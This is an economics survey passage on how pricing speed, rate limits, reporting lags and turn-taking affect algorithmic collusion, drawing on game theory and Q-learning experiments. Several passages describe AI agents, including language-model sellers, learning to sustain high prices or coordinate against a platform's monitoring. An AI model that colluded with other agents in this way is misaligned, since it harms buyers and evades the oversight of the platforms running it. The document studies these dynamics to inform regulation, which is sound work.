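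A model of two sellers shows why a reliable reaction raises prices. Neither seller has any costs, and each sells

$$q_j = 1 - p_j + p_k,$$

where *p*ₖ is the other seller's price. If both set prices at the same moment, each charges 1 and earns 1. Now let one seller react immediately while the other is stuck with its price for the whole period. The fast seller's best reply to a price *p* is (1 + *p*)/2, which is below *p* whenever *p* is above 1. It therefore always undercuts, but it also follows the slow seller halfway up or down.

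The slow seller knows that if it cuts its price by 0.10, the fast seller will cut by 0.05, so it will win only half the customers it would have won against a fixed price. This makes cutting its price less rewarding and raising it less costly. The slow seller charges 1.50 and earns 1.125, while the fast seller charges 1.25 and earns 1.5625. Both earn more than they would at equal speeds, and the fast seller gains more.

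The fast seller only does what is most profitable at each moment, so it makes no threat. The result would hold even if neither seller cared about the next period, so lowering the discount factor would not undo it. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) conclude that antitrust law cannot solve a problem that arises without collusion, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the period remains after the fast seller reacts. The table shows the results of Brown and MacKay's formula for four speed ratios, assuming customers arrive evenly over time.

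| Fast seller's pricing times for each one of the slow seller's | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 7 (daily against weekly) | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 168 (hourly against weekly) | 1.50 | 1.25 |

A cap that binds only some agents can therefore do harm. If two sellers both reprice every hour and the platform restricts one of them to weekly changes, prices rise from 1.00 to 1.50 and 1.25. A platform could create this difference unintentionally, for example by giving large sellers faster access to its systems. Sellers can also buy a speed advantage elsewhere. Brown and MacKay (2025) mention a repricing service whose basic plan updates hourly and whose premium plan reacts to competitors within 90 seconds.

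Slowing only the fastest seller helps little unless the cap brings it close to its rival's speed. If a seller that changes prices hourly is limited to daily changes while its rival still changes prices weekly, about four-fifths of the price increase remains. A cap on the average rate of changes would do even less, because the fast seller needs only one change to respond to each of its rival's weekly changes.

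Even a uniform maximum may not produce equal speeds, because sellers can choose to change prices less often than the rule allows. In the model, two sellers that both price twice per period each earn a profit of 1. If one prices only once, it earns 1.08 and its rival earns 1.21. Brown and MacKay point out that a seller would pay up to 8 per cent of its profit to become the slower one. A platform that wants equal speeds would have to set common pricing times and prevent sellers from committing to skip them.

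Equalising speeds can also make collusion more attractive. In this market, two sellers that collude fully each charge 1.50 and earn 1.50. A seller that reacts instantly earns 1.5625 by competing, so it has no reason to join a cartel that treats both members alike. Once the platform equalises speeds, each seller earns only 1 by competing, so both gain from colluding, and a return to competition becomes a real punishment. Brown and MacKay argue more generally that pricing algorithms that raise competitive profits also soften punishment, which can make collusion less likely.

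Brown and MacKay estimated the effect of differences in pricing technology in the allergy market by fitting a model of demand to the five retailers' relative prices and estimated market shares. They then calculated what each would charge if all five set prices simultaneously. Compared with that benchmark, the differences in technology raised average prices by 5.2 per cent and profits by 9.6 per cent, and lowered consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) by 4.1 per cent. Retailer A gained most, with 22 per cent more profit. If the effects applied to all the personal care products that these retailers sell online, buyers would lose about $300 million a year.

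In the calibration, speed raises all five retailers' prices but does not explain why the slow retailers charge so much more than A. With simultaneous pricing, D would still charge about 32 per cent more than A, compared with 28 per cent in the model fitted to the actual prices. In the model, D and E are expensive mainly because more of their customers consider no other retailer.

The estimate of 5 per cent also depends on strong assumptions. Brown and MacKay used Google searches as a stand-in for market shares and assumed that all five retailers had the same costs. They also assumed that fast retailers react before slower ones have made meaningful sales, whereas the observed reactions took about two to three days of a seven-day cycle. When fast retailers take longer to react, slower ones have less reason to raise their prices, so this last assumption probably makes the estimate too high.

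Brown and MacKay argue that preventing these price increases would require limiting firms' ability to react to rivals' prices. They first suggest prohibiting algorithms from using rivals' prices directly, while still allowing frequent changes in response to demand. Restrictions on collecting or storing rivals' prices might be easier to enforce. They also suggest regulating how often firms update both their prices and their algorithms, which could restore simultaneous pricing, and note that Austria and Australia have regulated how often petrol prices change. They acknowledge that such measures do not fit easily within most countries' existing law.

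A platform can impose many of these rules through its own terms, but it may not want to. Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper finds that a platform that prioritizes sellers' profits benefits from giving some sellers faster algorithms, because this softens competition without any coordination. A platform that also sells its own products has an incentive to keep the speed advantage for itself.

### Limits on changing the algorithm

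A pricing algorithm commits the seller to a rule that rivals can count on until the algorithm's owner revises it. A limit on price changes therefore restricts how often the price can change under that rule, while a limit on changes to the algorithm restricts how often the rule itself can change.

If the fast seller in the two-seller market commits to matching any price at once, the slow seller sells the same quantity at any price up to 1.50, the point at which customers start to leave the market. The slow seller therefore raises its price to 1.50, the collusive price, even if it cares only about today's profit.

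Brown and MacKay show that a fast seller with a lasting commitment can do better still by threatening to undercut any rival that charges less than a target price. Compared with full collusion, the seller can earn more and buyers can end up worse off. In their simulations, prices moved quickly to this outcome when the slower seller used a learning rule.

Equal speeds are not always enough either. In their earlier paper, Brown and MacKay let both sellers commit to rules that react very quickly to each other. If each charges 1 plus a third of the other's price, both end up at 1.50. Neither can gain by switching to another rule, because the other would partly match any price cut. These rules contain no sudden punishment, and an observer without detailed knowledge of demand could not tell them apart from ordinary competitive reactions.

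Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, examine what happens when sellers can revise such rules from time to time. Their two sellers' algorithms respond almost instantly to each other's prices, while chances to revise the algorithms arrive at random, μ times a year on average. The weight on what happens after the next revision is

$$\beta = \frac{\mu}{r+\mu},$$

which is about 0.99 with five revisions a year and interest of 5 per cent.

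If two sellers can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price, there are four possible algorithms: always charge the competitive price, always charge the monopoly price, copy the rival, or do the opposite. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B does better by copying A than by always charging the competitive price too. Copying earns B just as much for now, and when A can next revise its algorithm, A's best choice is to copy as well and start from the monopoly price, so both keep charging that price.

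Permanent competition is therefore not an equilibrium, although it always is one in an ordinary repeated game. Lamba and Zhuk prove that, for two standard forms of demand, prices always converge to the monopoly level. With more than two prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

The proof assumes that a seller revising its algorithm considers only the rival's current one. When Lamba and Zhuk let sellers respond to the whole history of algorithms, the usual relation between patience and collusion reversed. Low patience rules out collusion in the standard repeated game, but here rarer revisions ruled out competition. In a numerical example, monopoly pricing was the only outcome when β was 0.4. When β was 0.85, competition was also possible, as were outcomes that left one seller worse off than under competition.

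This reversal would rarely matter in practice if interest is the only source of discounting, because a β of 0.4 would mean one revision every 30 years. Even a seller that revises its algorithm only once a year has a β of about 0.95. The result still weakens the case for slowing changes to algorithms as a remedy for collusion. Hammond and colleagues suggest limits on learning updates for the most important systems, and a platform might similarly require sellers to register their pricing programs and leave them unchanged while it audits them. Either rule could make the agents easier to oversee, but it would also strengthen the commitment that supports high prices in these models.

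A limit on price changes works against that commitment. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, a seller learns its rival's algorithm by trying prices and watching how the rival responds, which takes at most as many price changes as there are possible prices. A seller that can change its price every minute can test 100 prices in less than two hours. If it is limited to one change a day, the test takes more than three months, and a rival that revises its algorithm five times a year will on average have replaced the algorithm before the test ends.

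## Slower action and delayed reports when agents see each other imperfectly

The patience argument for rate limits assumes that sellers see each other's prices exactly. That fits shops that post their prices online, but not agents that offer private discounts, submit sealed bids or share a database without seeing each other's queries. Such agents must infer what the others did from noisy signals. A longer interval between moves makes collusion harder by delaying punishment, but it also makes collusion easier by letting more evidence build up before anyone decides whether to punish. If the extra evidence matters more than the delay, a rate limit helps the colluders.

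### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that sell identical goods and choose how much to produce. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output. The price depends on total output and on random swings in demand, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or only that demand was weak.

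The firms collude by restricting output and agreeing on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below the trigger, they return to competitive output for a fixed time and then resume colluding. A firm that secretly produces more earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the gain from producing slightly more exactly balances the added risk, so no firm overproduces.

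Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak. Every firm can work out that nobody cheated, but they fight anyway, because if a low price had no consequences, overproducing would carry no risk and the arrangement would collapse. Once the war has started, producing the competitive output is also each firm's best response to the others.

These wars are costly. Let *x* be the extra profit per period from colluding, *F* the probability that weak demand pushes the price below the trigger, and *T* − 1 the length of a price war in periods. In Green and Porter's model, the arrangement is worth

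$$\frac{x}{1-\delta+(\delta-\delta^{T})\,F}$$

more to a firm than permanent competition. With δ = 0.99, ten-period price wars and a 5 per cent chance of triggering one, this comes to about 68*x*, compared with 100*x* if there were no price wars. False alarms therefore destroy almost a third of the gain from colluding.

In Green and Porter's model, repeated price collapses are part of a working cartel. They used this result to argue against observers who often took such collapses as a sign that firms kept trying and failing to form a cartel, and who concluded that the market needed no intervention. A platform therefore cannot conclude that its sellers are competing just because their prices crash from time to time.

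### Patience, speed and reporting lags

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates three changes that seem to make players more patient: a lower interest rate r, a shorter period Δ over which players hold their actions fixed, and a shorter delay before they receive accumulated information. If players observe each other's actions perfectly, the three changes are equivalent, because each raises the discount factor δ = e^(−rΔ). If they observe each other imperfectly, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

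In their model, the partners play a prisoner's dilemma. They learn about each other's behaviour only from events that occur at random times (a Poisson process), at an average rate that depends on what the partners do. For example, suppose the two agents that share a database now earn their earlier payoffs per day, with 10 each if both hold back, 4 each if both grab and 16 for one that grabs alone. Neither sees the other's queries. Each learns about the other only from a shared log of timeouts, which average one a day if both hold back and three a day if one of them grabs.

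Suppose both hold back until the log looks suspicious, and then both grab for ever. No punishment is harsher, because an agent can always secure 4 by grabbing. Let *p* be the probability that one period's log triggers the punishment although both held back, and *q* the probability if one agent grabbed. The average payoff *v* from this arrangement satisfies

$$v = (1-\delta)\,10 + \delta\,[(1-p)\,v + 4p].$$

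Grabbing for one period gains 6, so the threat deters it if

$$6\,(1-\delta) \le \delta\,(q-p)(v-4).$$

Rearranging the first equation gives (1 − δ)(10 − *v*) = δ*p*(*v* − 4). Together with the second condition, this means that

$$v \le 10 - \frac{6p}{q-p} = 10 - \frac{6}{L-1}, \qquad L = \frac{q}{p}.$$

In general, the payoff is at most the cooperative payoff minus *g*/(*L* − 1), where *g* is the gain from deviating and *L* is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the suspicious log is if somebody cheated. The deduction is the payoff lost to false alarms. It doesn't depend directly on the discount factor, but patient agents have more to lose, so even a small chance of punishment deters them, and they can reserve punishment for logs that would be very unlikely without cheating.

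A short period removes this option. The log for a single minute almost never contains more than one timeout, and one timeout is only about three times as likely if an agent grabbed. With *L* close to 3, the payoff is limited to about 7. Over a whole day, the agents can wait for eight or more timeouts, which are over a thousand times as likely if one of them grabbed all day.

The table shows the best payoff the agents can reach if they always behave alike. The arrangement lasts 100 days on average, and the chance that it ends is the agents' only reason to discount the future. They can use a shared random draw to decide borderline cases.

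| Agents can change their behaviour once every | Best average payoff per day |
|---|---|
| Second | 7.0 |
| Minute | 7.3 |
| Hour | 9.5 |
| Day | 10.0 |
| 60 days | 10.0 |
| 70 days | 4.0 |

Slowing the agents from one move a minute to one a day removes nearly all the loss from false alarms. If moves are more than about 69 days apart, however, one period of undetected grabbing is worth more than all future cooperation, and the arrangement collapses, as the usual argument predicts. If the agents are more patient because the arrangement lasts 1,000 days on average, the payoff with one move a minute rises from 7.3 to 9.2. Greater patience and faster moves therefore have opposite effects here, although they would be equivalent under perfect monitoring.

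Delaying only the reports has a similar effect. If the agents can change their behaviour at any moment but receive the log once a day, they can reach a payoff of about 9.3, compared with 7 if they see every timeout as it happens. A single threat of punishment at the end of the day deters grabbing throughout that day, so the agents risk a false alarm once a day instead of at every moment. The payoff stays below 10 because the test must also deter an agent from grabbing for only a few minutes, which barely changes the log.

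The results are worse for the agents if events indicate effort instead of cheating. Suppose the log records completed joint jobs, with three a day on average if both hold back and one a day if somebody grabs. The most suspicious log is then an empty one, and its likelihood ratio over a period of Δ days is

$$L = e^{(3-1)\Delta}.$$

Over one hour this is only 1.09, because an empty hour is common whatever the agents do. The payoff can exceed 4 only if *L* is above 2, which requires a period of at least 8.3 hours. With shorter periods and immediate reports, this kind of cooperation is impossible however patient the agents are. With timeouts, some cooperation is possible at any speed.

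The same calculation applies if the two agents are a cartel and the events are lost sales. A live feed would therefore help a platform that wants to prevent collusion, and a daily summary would help one that wants its agents to ration a shared resource.

### Continuous noise

Fast-moving agents can still cooperate to some extent when information arrives through sudden (Poisson) events. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows that they cannot when noisy information arrives continuously. In its model, two firms selling identical goods choose how much to supply, and the price depends on total supply plus noise. As the interval between decisions shrinks towards zero, the most the firms can earn falls to the competitive profit.

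Overproduction is harder to detect over shorter intervals because the average price is noisier. Over an interval of length Δ, overproducing lowers the expected average price by a fixed amount, while the standard deviation of that average is σ/√Δ, where σ measures the noise. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's example, the expected price is 1 − *Q* at total supply *Q*, costs are zero and σ is 0.03 when time is in years. If the firms split the monopoly output and one of them deviates in the most profitable way, the expected price falls from 0.50 to 0.375. That drop is about four standard deviations if the firms decide once a year, but only 0.4 if they decide 100 times a year and 0.2 if they decide daily.

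Shorter intervals also reduce the gain from a single deviation, so a smaller increase in the risk of punishment is enough to deter it. But the probability of a false alarm in each interval falls more slowly than the interval length Δ, so false alarms per year grow without limit as Δ shrinks, nearly in proportion to 1/√Δ. With Poisson events, false alarms per year level off instead.

At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the scope for collusion in this example falls once the firms decide more often than about once a year. At 100 decisions a year, collusion can raise profits by at most 1.5 per cent above the competitive level, while splitting the monopoly profit would raise them by 12.5 per cent.

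The firms cannot solve this by agreeing to ignore the price until the end of the month. A firm that sees high prices in the first half of the month knows a price war is unlikely and produces more in the second half. After low prices, it would cut back to avoid a war, but it expects its rival to share that cost. Both therefore overproduce from the start. They would need something that prevents them from reacting during the month, and a platform's rate limit could do that.

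Real cartels have looked for such restraints. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, first tried to collude on a target price. The attempt failed, and they could not tell from the price who was overproducing. They then had their trade association collect each company's output every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Their information now arrived more slowly and covered individual companies. *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) studies markets of this kind, where sales are public but prices are not. Firms in these markets cannot sustain collusion by punishing all firms alike, but they can by treating firms differently according to their sales.

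Delayed information can also revive collusion when firms move very fast. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that if firms see prices only after a lag *d*, they can collude for a stretch of length *d*, compete for the next stretch while the data arrive, and then decide whether to punish based on the whole first stretch. An independent industry survey published at fixed intervals can have the same effect, since firms can ignore the live price and judge each other by the survey.

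Collusion breaks down when firms can secretly choose their own speed, because each wants to be as fast as possible so it can react to the price as it develops. A platform that lets agents choose their speed therefore benefits from their inability to commit to acting slowly. A uniform speed limit can undo this benefit by keeping them all slow, which helps them collude.

The harm a limit does depends on the amount of noise. In the numerical example, allowing one decision a day would not revive collusion, because even one decision every three or four days leaves it almost worthless. In the database example, a limit of one change an hour makes a large difference. A platform would need to know both how long the interval is and how much agents can learn about each other during it.

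Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the argument in the laboratory in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Their players repeatedly chose output, saw a noisy price and had to wait different lengths of time before changing output. Under noisy monitoring, the ability to react quickly no longer helped them collude. That finding undermines the usual case for slowing agents down in such markets, but it does not show the complete breakdown of collusion that Sannikov and Skrzypacz predict for very fast players.

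### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The impossibility result requires continuous noise, without sudden events. Much of what an AI agent observes comes as separate events, such as a lost auction, a failed request or a cancelled order. If these events are evidence of cheating, the Poisson analysis fits better, and fast agents may keep part of the gain from colluding. Continuous noise better describes what an agent sees when it watches an average price or the load on a server.

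The signal must also reveal only what the agents do in total. If sellers' products are visibly different, or a log names the agent behind each query, agents can reward and punish each other individually. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect small differences between products to matter little, because each firm's signal still gives almost the same information about both firms. But a platform that publishes results by agent loses most of this protection against collusion.

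Both models assume that everyone sees the same signal at the same time, but AI agents often query a data feed at different moments. *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal* (Fudenberg and Olszewski, 2011) examines this problem for one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones, such as a firm and its customers. If the signals are Poisson events, small differences in observation times have no effect in the limit of very frequent observation. If the signal moves continuously, these differences can reduce the best payoff from trigger strategies. A player that sees a value close to the trigger cannot tell whether the other saw a value above or below it, so the two may fail to switch together. Staggered observation would therefore make this kind of collusion even harder.

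Side payments do not restore collusion in most cases. Fines paid between firms would cost the group nothing, unlike price wars, but the price doesn't reveal who overproduced, so a payment that discourages one firm from overproducing encourages the other. This holds even with binding payment contracts, as long as the firms cannot also destroy unlimited amounts of money.

Capacity limits are an exception. Suppose neither firm can produce more than the monopoly quantity. The firms take turns: one sells at full capacity while the other sells nothing and receives the revenue. The active firm cannot overproduce, and the idle firm would only reduce its own revenue by producing. Together they earn the full monopoly profit, even when they act quickly. A platform could create this situation by accident if it caps how much each agent may sell and its agents can pay each other. Capping how often agents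 change their output does not have this effect.

None of these results apply to agents that keep prices high without threatening punishment, as the Gemini and Claude sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* mostly did. Such agents do not fight price wars, so noise cannot trigger one. This may be why adding noise failed to reduce collusion among the language-model agents in *Position*, although that experiment does not establish the reason.

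Learning programs can behave much more like Green and Porter's firms. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) placed Q-learners in a market adapted from Green and Porter's model. After enough time to finish learning, the programs colluded without being told to and without communicating. Low prices set off price wars that were harsh at first and gradually faded, and either a drop in demand or a deviation could start one. The Q-learners managed this without an explicit agreement, although Green and Porter had thought it natural to assume one for their similar scheme because it is complex and needs close coordination.

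This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns ever shorter intervals. Calvano and colleagues show that programs can learn to collude despite noise, but they don't show that programs can do so at any speed. The doubt about their earlier experiment also applies here, because a price war after a low price does not by itself prove that the threat of one deters deviation.

The interval between moves also affects such a program differently from a firm. The program's discount factor is usually fixed per move, so faster moves make each observation noisier without making the program more patient from one move to the next. If its collusion depends on detecting deviations, faster moves should therefore weaken that collusion more than they would weaken collusion by a firm that discounts by calendar time. Slower moves would reverse that effect, but the program would also take longer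 to learn.

### Waiting for late reports

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows how patient players can collude despite delayed reports when the signals themselves are accurate. Suppose every report arrives at most *K* periods late. The players divide time into *K* + 1 separate games, or threads. With a lag of up to two days, one thread consists of days 1, 4, 7 and so on, another of days 2, 5, 8, and the last of days 3, 6, 9. In each thread, players respond only to what happened earlier in the same thread, and by then the reports on those earlier periods have all arrived.

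Each thread is then an ordinary repeated game without a lag, but with the lower discount factor δ^(*K*+1). If sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome without the lag, they can also sustain it with the lag, though they may need to be more patient. This holds whether the signals are exact or noisy.

Two identical sellers that set prices daily and see each other's prices up to 29 days late would need 30 threads. Each thread needs a discount factor of at least 1/2, so the daily δ must be at least 0.977. If the sellers discount only for interest, δ is far above that, and a month's delay would not stop them from colluding. If their arrangement breaks down once a week on average, a four-day lag is enough to make the monopoly price unsustainable.

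Fudenberg and colleagues also allow for lags of random length that each player observes privately, and for reports that occasionally never arrive. Patient players can still cooperate if there are two of them and the signals are almost exact, or if the players share noisy signals and can send each other messages. By contrast, the batches studied by Pearce and colleagues reach everyone at once, so each player knows what the others know.

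The method requires every report to include the date of the action it describes. Without dates, a seller that learns of a price cut cannot tell which thread it belongs to. Fudenberg and colleagues consider it unclear how players would interpret undated reports when the expected behaviour changes over time. A platform that delays reports might therefore weaken collusion further by omitting the dates, although a cartel that always charges the same price could recognise a deviation without them.

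The table gives the predictions for patient agents that rely on punishment, with each change measured against fast moves and immediate reports.

| What agents see | Change | Predicted effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | Slower moves | Harder, but prevented only if the interval is long compared with the expected life of the arrangement |
| Exact actions | Later reports | Harder in the same way, since patient agents can wait |
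| Sudden events that point to cheating | Slower moves | Easier at first, then impossible at very long intervals |
| Sudden events that point to cheating | Later reports | Easier, unless the lag is very long |
| Continuous noise about the total | Slower moves | Possible again after being impossible at high speed, then impossible at very long intervals |
| Continuous noise about the total | Later reports | Possible again, unless the lag is very long |

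## Acting at the same time, in turn or at random times

Two sellers that change their prices equally often can still compete very differently, depending on when each moves relative to the other. If they move simultaneously, neither knows the other's new price when it chooses its own. If they alternate, each responds to a price that the other cannot change until its next turn. They can also move at independent random times, usually modeled by giving each seller a Poisson clock, which is equally likely to ring at any moment, however long ago it last rang. Two independent Poisson clocks practically never ring at the same instant, so each seller again responds to a price that its rival cannot change until the rival's own clock rings.

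A platform can publish all price changes on the hour, let sellers change prices in turn, or delay each change by a random amount of time. The timing that best prevents collusion may not be best for cooperation or stability.

### Taking turns

Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, study two firms that sell identical goods and take turns setting prices. The cheaper firm gets every customer, and firms with equal prices split the market. Each firm bases its price only on the other's current price, so neither keeps track of who cut prices first. In their example, production costs nothing, demand at price *p* is 1 − *p*, and firms can charge only multiples of 1/6. The table shows two ways of responding to the rival's price. Each is an equilibrium if both firms use it and are patient enough.

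| Rival's current price | Profit of a firm alone in the market at that price (in 36ths) | Response in the steady-price equilibrium | Response in the price-cycle equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 9 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 1/6 or 1/2, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

In the steady-price equilibrium, both firms settle at the monopoly price of 1/2 and earn 4.5 each per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1/3 earns 8 until the rival's turn. The rival then cuts to 1/6 and takes the whole market. The first firm can end the price war by returning to 1/2, but it sells nothing until the rival's next turn, when the rival also returns to 1/2. Over these three periods, the firm that cut its price earns 8, instead of the 13.5 it would have earned by staying at 1/2.

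The rival cuts its price to 1/6 because that is its most profitable response to a price of 1/3, whatever happened before. A platform rule against retaliating for past price cuts would be hard to apply because the response looks like ordinary competition.

In the price-cycle equilibrium, known as an Edgeworth cycle, the firms undercut each other step by step until the price reaches cost. Each then waits for the other to raise its price, because the firm that does so first sells nothing for a while and is then undercut. Eventually one raises its price to 5/6 and the undercutting starts again. Each firm undercuts because it expects the other to undercut anyway, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling.

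Maskin and Tirole prove that patient firms end up with either a steady price or a price cycle, and that neither is close to full competition. If the steps between possible prices are small enough, a steady price gives the firms together at least four-sevenths of the monopoly profit. Symmetric cycles give them at least half. If the same firms set prices at the same time instead of in turn, and still ignored the past, they would earn almost nothing.

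Taking turns makes this difference because it lets one firm lead. A firm that raises its price from near cost knows that its rival will see the new price before moving again and can then earn more by slightly undercutting it than by staying near cost. The market price therefore rises, and the first firm can undercut the rival on its next turn. If the firms moved simultaneously and had no memory, the rival would not respond to the increase, so the first firm would only lose sales.

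Simultaneous pricing therefore prevents collusion only if agents ignore past prices, because agents that remember them can collude through the threat of a price war. The effect of patience also depends on what the firms choose. In a companion model where firms take turns choosing quantities or capacities instead of prices, more patience makes the outcome more competitive.

A platform that lets sellers choose when to set prices should expect them to avoid moving at the same time. Maskin and Tirole let each firm sit out a period and found that firms that start by moving simultaneously end up alternating. A firm gives up little by sitting out when simultaneous pricing earns almost nothing, and alternating then earns each firm at least a quarter of the monopoly profit. In Brown and MacKay's model, sellers have a similar incentive to avoid pricing at the same time, but a seller does so by becoming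 slower than its rival.

### Learning programs that take turns

Maskin and Tirole's theory shows which outcomes are stable, but not whether programs would find them. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, tested this with two Q-learning programs that took turns setting prices in the same kind of market, each seeing only the other's current price. In the main simulation, the programs chose from the seven prices in the table above. Klein ran it 1,000 times, and each run lasted 500,000 periods, or almost a year at one move a minute.

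In 667 runs, the programs reached a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy. In 241 of these runs, they earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices fell for a few periods before jumping back up, and that program lost money overall. Programs with a low discount factor learned to compete.

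This is stronger evidence of deterrence than a forced price cut alone, because Klein also calculated each program's best response to the other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, only one of 1,024 pairs passed a comparable test. Klein's short price list probably explains much of the difference, since almost none of the runs ended in an equilibrium when Klein increased the number of prices from 7 to 25.

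With 25 prices, the programs mostly fell into Edgeworth cycles. In theory, firms choose at random who raises the price first, but Q-learning programs cannot learn to randomise, so one program always raised its price first. The other program earned around the monopoly profit or more, and the one that went first earned less. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, which Klein set high by using the profit from the most competitive Edgeworth cycle instead of zero.

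Uncertainty makes such collusion harder. Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends Klein's simulation to uncertain markets. Steady prices and cycles persist if the uncertainty is not too large, but beyond that only price wars remain. Profits still exceed the competitive level.

Klein concludes that requiring firms to update their prices at exactly the same time would prevent this kind of collusion, as long as their programs cannot use past prices. Such memoryless programs cannot see a rival's current or past prices, but they can still reach high prices through spontaneous coupling, in which their estimates rise and fall together. This coupling depends on the programs moving at the same time, so Klein's remedy could replace one cause of high prices with another.

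### Random update times

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested how much collusion depends on sellers updating their prices at the same time. They put two Q-learning programs in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, but in continuous time. Each program updates its price at random times set by its own Poisson clock, and both clocks have the same average rate. Whenever one program updates, the other also updates with probability *q*, so they always update together if *q* is 1 and update independently if *q* is 0.

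Values in between are more synchronous than they may appear, because either program's clock can trigger a joint update. The share of each program's updates that coincide with its rival's is

$$\frac{2q}{1+q},$$

which is two-thirds when *q* is 0.5. A higher *q* also produces more updates in the same time, so the researchers shortened the more synchronous simulations to keep the number of updates equal.

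In a real market, *q* could measure how quickly one seller's software detects and reacts to another's price change. It could also measure how often the same event, such as a surge in demand, triggers both sellers' programs. If price changes pass through a platform's own system, the platform can set *q* itself.

The programs were of three kinds:

- **Memoryless programs** know nothing about the rival's prices and keep one estimate for each of their own.
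- **Average-price programs** know their own last price and the average price the rival has charged since their own last update.
- **Current-price programs** know their own last price and the rival's price at the moment of the update.

All three kinds of program learn from the average profit they earned since their last update. The memoryless programs explore at a constant rate, while the other two explore less over time.

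| What the programs know | Always updating together (*q* = 1) | Updating independently (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | High prices, except with a lot of exploration | Close to competitive |
| Rival's average price | Collusion, with a clear pattern of price wars and recovery | Profits barely above those of programs that choose at random, and hardly any such pattern |
| Rival's current price | Collusion, with the same clear pattern | Profits still very high, and the pattern persists |

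Memoryless programs need to update in sync because spontaneous coupling works only if both return to the monopoly price of 1.92 at nearly the same time. If they update at independent times, one program, A, returns first. It earns only 0.12 until B's next update, while B earns 0.37 at the competitive price of 1.47. A learns that the high price is bad and B learns that the low price is good, so the return to the monopoly price fails.

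Conjeaud and colleagues showed this by changing the timing partway through a simulation. Two memoryless programs chose between a high and a low price, updating together 100,000 times. They alternated between phases of high and low prices, as spontaneous coupling predicts. When the researchers then switched *q* from 1 to 0, the programs' estimates fell steadily. The programs failed to return to high prices together and ended up charging the low price most of the time.

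In the market with 20 prices, competition could produce a collusion index of up to 0.043 because the programs could not choose prices between the steps, so the researchers counted anything below this as competitive. More exploration reduced collusion at first, but a lot of exploration raised the index again because random prices are often high. A platform that sees high prices from programs that explore a lot therefore cannot assume that they are coordinating.

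The results for average-price programs are harder to interpret because updating at the same time also changes the information these programs get. If both programs update together, the rival's price never changes between updates, so its average is the price it charged. With independent clocks, the rival changes its price at least once in half of the intervals between a program's updates, and the average then mixes different prices. A price cut just before an update barely affects that average. Some of the collusion may therefore disappear because the programs get worse information, not because of the timing itself.

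Current-price programs do not have this problem, and they still collude when their clocks are fully independent. This fits the theory, since Maskin and Tirole note that their results also hold if firms keep each price for a random, Poisson-distributed time instead of taking strict turns. Random timing is therefore a weak remedy where sellers can look up each other's current prices, as they can in most online shops.

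To detect punishment, the researchers forced price cuts on trained and untrained programs, compared the reactions with a measure that ignores differences in speed, and checked whether a clustering algorithm could separate the two groups. A clear separation shows that training produced a common pattern of reaction, but not that the reaction makes price cuts unprofitable. Earlier tests with forced price cuts had the same limitation.

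The study covers only two sellers, one family of algorithms and simulated demand. The results for programs that know the rival's prices rest on ten runs for each value of *q*. Each program needed a million updates, which would take almost two years at one a minute. *Artificial Collusion* criticises research of this kind for committing competitors to the same Q-learning algorithm, and that objection applies here too. The results also don't show how random timing would affect language-model agents that start at high prices and rarely retaliate.

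Conjeaud and colleagues nevertheless suggest that adding noise to update times can reduce collusion, and they present their results as an argument against rules such as Western Australia's, which makes petrol stations change prices at the same time once a day. Their findings support adding noise mainly in markets where agents cannot see each other's current prices.

### Staggered choices and coordination

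Taking turns can also help agents that want to cooperate. Suppose two agents exchange data and must each choose a format. Each gets 10 per period if both use the new format, 4 if both use the old one and 0 if their formats differ. This is a pure coordination game because the agents always get the same payoff.

If both agents choose simultaneously in every period, they can stay with the old format for ever, because neither gains by switching alone and neither can see the other switch before choosing. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) shows that this cannot happen if patient players take turns. An agent that switches to the new format gets 0 for one period, but the other agent then sees the change and follows. With the same discount factor δ as before, switching is worth an average of 10δ per period and staying is worth 4, so the old format cannot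 last if δ is above 0.4.

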